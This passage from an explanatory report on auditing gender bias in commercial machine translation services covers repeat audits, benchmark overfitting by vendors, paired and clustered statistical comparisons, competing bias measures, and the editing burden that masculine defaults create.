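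But the 2019 and 2020 figures have different denominators. Google's 72.3% for 2020 is 2,125 correct translations out of the 2,941 that were clearly masculine or feminine, while the 2019 score counts unscorable translations as errors. If the 2020 denominator includes neutral and unscorable translations, it rises to 3,168. Google then has 2,125 correct, or 67.1%, and Microsoft has 2,281, or 72.0%, so Microsoft's score falls from 2019 instead of rising.

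The 2019 set also contained 240 sentences that do not reveal the person's gender, and the paper does not explain how they were scored in its accuracy figure. If they were all counted as errors, removing them would raise the 2019 scores to 63.3% for Google and 79.0% for Microsoft.

| How the scores are compared | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 as published; 2020 with only masculine and feminine translations | 59.4% → 72.3% (+12.9) | 74.1% → 78.4% (+4.3) |
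| 2019 as published; 2020 with every output | 59.4% → 67.1% (+7.7) | 74.1% → 72.0% (−2.1) |
| 2019 without neutral sentences, if all counted as errors; 2020 with every output | 63.3% → 67.1% (+3.8) | 79.0% → 72.0% (−7.0) |

The scoring methods add further uncertainty. The automatic method used in 2019 agreed with human annotators 87% of the time, whereas a check of the 2020 list found no errors. Suppose that a service gets 72% of sentences right and that a program misjudges 13% of both the right and the wrong translations. The measured accuracy would be 0.72 × 0.87 + 0.28 × 0.13 = 66%. Switching to an accurate list would add six points even if the translations stayed the same. The 2020 test also left out 720 of the sentences used in 2019.

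Google may well have improved and Microsoft may have got worse, but the published scores are not enough to establish either. If the files of German translations from 2019 survive, someone could use the 2020 list to rescore the translations of the 3,168 sentences that both audits used.

### How to run a repeat audit

A repeat audit has to rule out each of these other explanations:

1. Send exactly the same sentences by the same route and with the same settings. If the vendor has withdrawn a setting, test both the closest equivalent and the new default, and report them separately.
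2. Send the whole set at least twice on the same day, in a different random order each time. The differences between these runs show how much the output varies when the service has probably not changed.
3. Query all the vendors within the same few hours. Otherwise, one of them may release a new model between its competitors' tests and its own.
4. Save every complete response before scoring anything.
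5. Score the old and new translations with the same version of the same program or word list. If a better scorer becomes available, rescore the old translations with it as well.
6. Compare the results sentence by sentence as well as by their averages.
7. Send a small, fixed selection of the sentences every month, and repeat the full audit when the results for that selection move.

Even a hand-made list from 2020 may lack a form such as "Entwickler:in" that a newer model produces, and the scorer would then count a gender-inclusive translation as wrong or inconclusive. After adding the missing forms, the auditor has to rescore the old translations too, in case some of them contain the same forms.

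Auditors can check their own tools by running an open translation model alongside the services, with random word choice turned off. The model's files do not change, so its translations and score should be the same every time, and any change in the score means there is an error in the scoring.

Monthly tests are frequent enough to separate the effects of most known upgrades. An auditor who tested DeepL's quality setting in March 2025 and again in April 2026 would have measured the combined effect of three upgrades, some of which might have offset others. Chen and colleagues planned to query their APIs every six months. Between March and August 2022, the accuracy of IBM's API for finding names in text fell from 50% to 45% on one test set.

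To see how the comparison works, return to the invented audit of 200 unambiguous sentences, in which a service got 135 right, 45 wrong and 20 unscorable. Six months later the auditor repeats it and gets these results:

| First test | Correct in second test | Wrong gender in second test | Unscorable in second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 12 | 2 | 135 |
| Wrong gender | 20 | 24 | 1 | 45 |
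| Unscorable | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | **149** | **41** | **10** | **200** |

Accuracy over all 200 sentences has risen from 67.5% to 74.5%, a net gain of 14 correct translations. Six of these come from sentences that became scorable or unscorable, and may have nothing to do with gender. The other eight are the difference between 20 corrected errors and 12 new ones.

Altogether, 32 translations switched between the right and the wrong gender. If only 10 had switched between two runs on the first day, the service has probably changed. The 20 corrections and 12 new errors are weaker evidence that it has improved, because chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five if corrections and new errors were equally likely. The auditor would need to test more sentences before reporting an improvement.

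### Could vendors tune their services to the test?

Using the same sentences for years makes scores comparable, but it also gives vendors time to prepare for them. Stanovsky and colleagues warned in 2019 that WinoMT "would probably be easy to overfit", meaning that a developer could raise a system's score on those sentences without improving it elsewhere. This may happen without cheating if a team keeps whichever version of its model does best on a well-known test.

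Vendors do use test sets of this kind. When Microsoft introduced Bing's gendered translations, it also published GATE, a collection of ambiguous English sentences with every gendered translation into Spanish, French and Italian, and called it "instrumental in our development process". Using a test set this way is sound engineering, but a high score for Bing on GATE would mainly show that Microsoft had met its own target. The announcement also cites Stanovsky and colleagues' paper, so Microsoft knew of WinoMT too. None of the published audits shows that a vendor trained a system on WinoMT or on Troles and Schmid's larger set.

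The October 2023 results suggest that DeepL had changed generally rather than in response to one paper. The change could look like a response because Treude and Hata had named their paper after the sentence "she elicits requirements", which produced "she" 43 times out of 100 in March and never in October. However, they had tested only Finnish, and in October Barclay and Sami also found "he or she" 331 times with Estonian as the intermediate language, 71 times with Turkish and 33 times with Hungarian. There is no earlier data for those three languages.

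To check for tuning, an auditor can keep a second set of sentences private, with the same design as the public set but different occupations and situations. If a service's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on the public set but only from 70% to 73% on the private one, the vendor has probably tuned the service to the public sentences, whether deliberately or not. If both scores rise by similar amounts, the improvement extends at least to new sentences of the same type.

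Every test sends the private test sentences to the vendors' servers, so they will not stay private forever. The auditor can replace some of them each year, running the old and new sentences together once so that a difference in difficulty is not mistaken for a change in the service. The old and new sentences would still share a grammatical pattern that a vendor could learn to handle, so the auditor should also rerun a sample of natural text, such as the TED talk sentences in MuST-SHE.

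## Deciding whether one service is less biased than another

When one service scores 72% in an audit and another scores 68%, the difference may come from the services or from the test. An auditor should rule out other explanations in this order: different sentences, different dates, different scoring, different languages and chance. The auditor should then ask how much the difference matters to someone using the translations.

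The first three checks are easy to meet if one team tested both services together, but scores taken from two separate papers usually fail at least one of them.

### Languages that some vendors lack

Averages over several languages can mislead even when one team did all the testing. In Kappl's test of translation from German, DeepL could not translate into Arabic or Hebrew. These are the average accuracies, with unscorable translations counted as failures:

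| Target languages | DeepL | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|
| All those the service offered | 65.1% (five languages) | 59.6% (seven languages) |
| The five that both offered | 65.1% | 64.2% |

DeepL's lead over SYSTRAN shrinks from 5.5 points to 0.9 when both averages cover the same languages. Arabic and Hebrew lowered SYSTRAN's average, but DeepL's average did not include them.

The average difference of 0.9 points is also little use to a customer who needs Spanish, where SYSTRAN was 11 points ahead, or Ukrainian, where DeepL was 16.5 points ahead. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which describes a system for rating translations, ranks competitors within each language pair for a related reason. Pooling the pairs would confuse the difficulty of a language with the quality of a system.

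### The WMT 2020 gender test

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual contest in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, added the WinoMT sentences to that year's news translation task. Their results list 19 submissions and four commercial online services that translated from English into one or more of Czech, German, Polish and Russian.

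When WinoMT was extended to Czech and Polish, the usual tools could not identify the gender in 10–15% of the translations. The researchers therefore listed the common translations of each occupation and checked those lists first, which cut the unidentified share to below 2%. In a sample of 300 translations per language, this method matched native speakers' judgments 96.3% of the time for Czech and 98.8% for Polish. Russian had no such list, and the gender in about 13% of its translations remained unidentified.

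The researchers counted unreadable translations as errors. An auditor could also calculate a score from only the sentences that were readable in every system's output, to compare all the systems on the same set.

These are the accuracy scores for the four commercial services and two of the submissions, one from the phone maker OPPO and one from eTranslation, the European Commission's system:

| | Czech | German | Polish | Russian |
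|---|---|---|---|---|
| online-a | 63.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| online-b | 56.9% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.8% |
| online-g | 62.0% | 62.2% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| online-z | 72.2% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 44.4% |
| OPPO | 78.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 43.2% |
| eTranslation | 70.9% | 71.3% | 68.8% | – |

One missing language reverses the ranking of eTranslation and OPPO. eTranslation averages 70.3% over its three languages and OPPO averages 66.5% over four, but OPPO leads by 74.3% to 70.3% on the three they share. The missing language is Russian, in which every system scored below 50%, partly because of the unreadable translations, so leaving it out raised eTranslation's average.

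Among the commercial services, online-z did best in Czech, online-a in German and online-g in Polish and Russian. Every system in every language was more accurate on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes. Some Polish errors also reflect the language, since the researchers found no feminine form in a standard Polish dictionary for 16 words, including "mechanic" and "surgeon". They accepted the masculine noun with "pani" ("Mrs") in front of it, but the systems translated women in these roles as feminine only 1.5% of the time.

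### Testing two services on the same sentences

Suppose that services A and B each translate 288 unambiguous sentences, the size of Kappl's set. A gets 170 right (59.0%) and B gets 160 right (55.6%). The two totals are consistent with very different results for individual sentences:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 130 | 40 | 30 | 88 |
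| Second case | 158 | 12 | 2 | 116 |

A test that treats the two scores as separate samples cannot distinguish these cases. It also overestimates the role of chance, because sentences that are hard for one service tend to be hard for the other. A paired test compares the services sentence by sentence. For right-or-wrong results, the standard choice is McNemar's test, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain. It ignores the sentences on which both services were right or both wrong, since these do not favour either one:

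χ² = (only A right − only B right)² ÷ (only A right + only B right)

The first case gives 100 ÷ 70 = 1.4, which is weak evidence. If the services were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 70 tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time. The second case gives 100 ÷ 14 = 7.1, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. This is strong evidence that A is better on sentences like these, even though the scores are the same in both cases.

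The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. For a split of 12 to 2, the exact probability is 1.3%, while the formula gives 0.8%.

A range for the difference is more useful than a statement of whether it is significant. A's lead is 3.5 points in both cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +9 points in the first and from +1 to +6 in the second. The first case does not show that the services are equally good, since A could be nine points better. To claim that they are, an auditor would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say two points, and then show that the whole interval lies between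 −2 and +2.

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) has already used a paired test, McNemar's test, with WinoMT to compare an open translation model before and after attempts to remove gender associations from it. But the study combined results from several versions of the experiment before testing them. If the same sentences appear repeatedly in the combined data, the study's very small p-values exaggerate the evidence.

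#### How many sentences are enough?

Card and colleagues warn that small test sets often miss real differences and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. If two services' results differ on about a quarter of 288 sentences, the true difference between the services has to be about eight percentage points for McNemar's test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a true difference of 3.5 points with the same probability would take about 1,600 sentences.

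In Kappl's test, Google and Microsoft were never more than five points apart, and in four of the seven languages the difference was five sentences or fewer. These differences are too small to rank the two reliably. DeepL's 16-point lead over Google in Spanish is much more convincing.

Testing more services also makes a chance result more likely. Three services form three pairs, which makes 24 comparisons across eight languages. The Bonferroni correction, which *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) recommends for multiple comparisons, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. The usual 5% becomes 1.7% for three comparisons and 0.2% for 24. The split of 12 to 2, at 1.3%, would pass the threshold for three comparisons but not for 24.

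If a service's translations vary between requests, the auditor can send each sentence several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from that variation but not the noise from the choice of sentences, which is a separate source of error, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

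### Thousands of sentences, 40 occupations

McNemar's test assumes that each sentence is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of many challenge sets. Troles and Schmid's 63,360 sentences with adjectives use only 40 occupations, and *Investigating gender bias in machine translation*, a comparison of DeepL and Google Translate from English into Italian, combines 40 occupations with three adjectives. If a service never uses the feminine word for "carpenter", it will get every sentence about a female carpenter wrong, so 50 such sentences only repeat the same finding.

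In an invented example, services A and B each translate 2,000 sentences, 50 for each of 40 occupations, half about women and half about men. Their translations are equally good except for ten occupations. For six of these, B gets the gender wrong in all 25 sentences about women, and A gets it right. For the other four, A gets it wrong in all 25, and B gets it right.

Service A alone is right on 150 sentences, and service B alone is right on 100. McNemar's statistic is 50² ÷ 250 = 10, which looks like very strong evidence of a difference. But the split by occupation is only six to four, and ten tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in four.

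To get a realistic range, an auditor can resample by occupation:

1. Draw 40 occupations at random from the list of 40, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each occupation drawn, take all its sentences with both services' results.
3. Calculate A's accuracy minus B's over these sentences.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

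In the example, A leads by 2.5 points. Resampling single sentences would give a range of about 1 to 4 points for that lead, but resampling occupations gives a range of about −5 to +10. B comes out ahead in about one in five of the occupation resamples.

Miller gives a formula that does the same job without random draws. Let *d* be the difference between the services on one sentence (1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, otherwise 0), *d̄* its average and *n* the number of sentences:

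standard error = (1 ÷ *n*) × √( Σ over occupations of (Σ over its sentences of (*d* − *d̄*))² )

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the difference. Here it is 3.9 points, five times the 0.8 points from treating the sentences as independent. The gap is rarely this large in real data, but Miller found that grouping questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error in one reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of their paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered comparisons.

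For sentences about two people, the auditor would normally group results by the occupation of the person whose gender is being scored. The other person's occupation can also affect the translation, so it is worth repeating the calculation grouped by that occupation. No calculation can compensate for a narrow choice of occupations. Adding 40 new ones would improve the audit far more than adding 2,000 sentences about the old ones.

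### Less biased by which measure?

A difference can be statistically secure and still not settle which service is less biased. In this invented example, three services translate 200 unambiguous sentences, 50 of each type. The first four rows show how many they got right:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 45 | 48 | 49 |
| Men in stereotypically female jobs | 25 | 42 | 48 |
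| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 45 | 40 | 13 |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| **Overall accuracy** | 70% | **80%** | 60% |
| **Gender gap** (accuracy for men − women) | **0 points** | 20 points | 74 points |
| **Stereotype gap** | 40 points | 16 points | **4 points** |

A has the smallest gender gap, B the highest accuracy and C the smallest stereotype gap. Each vendor could truthfully advertise its service as the least biased on one measure.

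C is the easiest to rule out. Its stereotype gap is small because it translates nearly everyone as masculine, whatever their job. The choice between A and B is harder. Both give 70% of the women the correct gender, and A has no gender gap only because it also gives 30% of the men the wrong one. On these figures, a woman translating her own biography has no reason to prefer A, and B is the better choice if she works in a stereotypically male job.

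Real systems show the same conflicts. In the WMT 2020 test, the submission zlabs-nlp had the smallest stereotype gap in Polish (4.3 points) but also the lowest accuracy (46.1%) and the largest gender gap (50.3 points). For German to Hebrew, Kappl found that Microsoft had the smallest gender gap of the four translation services tested (1.9 points) but the largest stereotype gap (20.9 points).

Kocmi and colleagues found that systems with better general translation quality tended to be more accurate on gender but to have slightly larger stereotype gaps. They conclude that better systems rely more on stereotypes, but part of the pattern may be arithmetic. If a system like C starts to translate more women with the correct gender, beginning with those in stereotypically female jobs, its accuracy and its stereotype gap will both rise.

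An auditor should name the main measure before collecting any translations and state the result in terms of that measure. "DeepL is less biased" is too vague for a reader to check, so the report should specify the measure, language and date, as in "In July 2020, DeepL correctly translated more references to women into German than Google Translate did."

### Naming vendors or hiding them

The WMT 2020 test labels four services "online-a", "online-b", "online-g" and "online-z". The contest's organisers collected these services' translations themselves, without submissions from the companies, and anonymised the services, as they usually do. Kocmi and colleagues do not identify the vendors, so the scores cannot support any claim about Google, Microsoft or DeepL.

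Anonymity keeps attention on a problem that all the systems share, and it may make publication easier where a vendor's terms restrict benchmarks. It may also help researchers who work for a vendor, such as Kocmi, who was at Microsoft, to publish comparisons with its competitors.

The gap between Google Translate and Microsoft Translator is too small to justify singling out either company. Kappl concludes that Google Translate was the weakest system overall, but its average score over the seven languages was 56.0%, compared with 56.7% for Microsoft. When unscorable translations are excluded, Google is slightly ahead, at 69.1% to 69.0%.

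A customer can't act on a score for an anonymized system such as "online-b", and another researcher can't repeat the test. Naming may also put pressure on vendors. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up an audit that had named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii for the poor performance of their face-analysis software on darker-skinned women. All three released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for this group by 17.7% to 30.4%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not targeted, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that naming helped, but without earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to it. The study also tested face analysis, not translation.

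WMT's practice of anonymising translation services has become harder to justify. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) names GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but still lists translation services as ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W. The organisers collected the output of all these systems themselves, so the lack of a submission does not explain why only the translation services are anonymised.

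Naming the vendors in a bias audit is usually better, as long as the auditor publishes the date, settings and uncertainty alongside the scores. Sending the results to the companies before publication would let them point out mistakes, such as a wrong setting.

### What a difference means for a user

In Troles and Schmid's July 2020 test, Google Translate got the gender wrong for about 23 more women in every 100 than DeepL did. How much extra correction that requires depends on the language and the text.

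Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured this work directly by asking 88 people to correct Google Translate's output so that it referred to either a woman or a man. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. In each of the six experiments, participants produced a feminine and a masculine version of each of 250 sentences, but nobody corrected the same sentence twice.

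The table shows the total time in hours and minutes, and the amount of editing as a percentage of the length of the corrected text:

| Source text and target language | Time, feminine / masculine | Editing, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies with a gender cue, Italian | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2% / 5.2% |
| First-person TED sentences, Italian | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1% / 3.2% |
| Ambiguous biographies, Italian | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5% / 5.5% |
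| Ambiguous biographies, Spanish | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9% / 5.8% |
| Ambiguous biographies, German | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6% / 2.5% |
| Ambiguous biographies, Italian, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2% / 1.8% |
| **Average** | **2:27 / 1:08** | **12.7% / 4.0%** |

The paper prints 5.47% for the masculine German versions, but its average and its relative difference both imply the 2.5% shown here.

Savoldi and colleagues summarise the result as twice the time and four times the edits for feminine versions. Their averages give 2.2 times the time and 3.2 times the edits. Calculating the edit ratio for each of the six experiments and averaging those ratios gives 3.9, which is close to "four times".

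The difference was smallest where the English text made the person's gender clear, but even there the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students worked faster than the professionals because they changed little except gendered words. They edited 242 of the 250 sentences for the feminine versions and only 38 for the masculine ones, which is perhaps the clearest sign of how much work the masculine default creates.

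The extra work can also cost money. Savoldi and colleagues applied typical industry prices to the Italian texts that the professionals corrected. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the feminine versions cost €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30. If it depends only on source length, both cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra work unpaid. The 14% difference in the first case arises because the price rises at 10% editing. The feminine versions averaged 10.9%, so slightly less editing would have made the prices equal.

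Automatic scores barely reflected these differences in effort. For each sentence, the researchers used the quality score BLEU to compare the machine translation with a feminine and a masculine human translation. The difference between the two BLEU scores correlated only weakly with the differences in editing (−0.19) and time (−0.18). A perfect match would be −1, because a higher BLEU score should mean less work. Other automatic quality scores showed similar trends. This is a good reason not to treat a gap in BLEU as a measure of harm, but the researchers did not test the kind of gender accuracy WinoMT measures, which may correlate better with editing effort.

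Savoldi and colleagues tested only Google Translate, so their study cannot rank the vendors. They justify this choice partly by citing evidence that gender bias varies little between commercial services. But by Troles and Schmid's counts, in a paper they also cite, DeepL is much more accurate than Google for women. Repeating the experiment with DeepL and Microsoft, using the same sentences and randomly assigning participants to a service, would show how much switching reduces a user's correction work.
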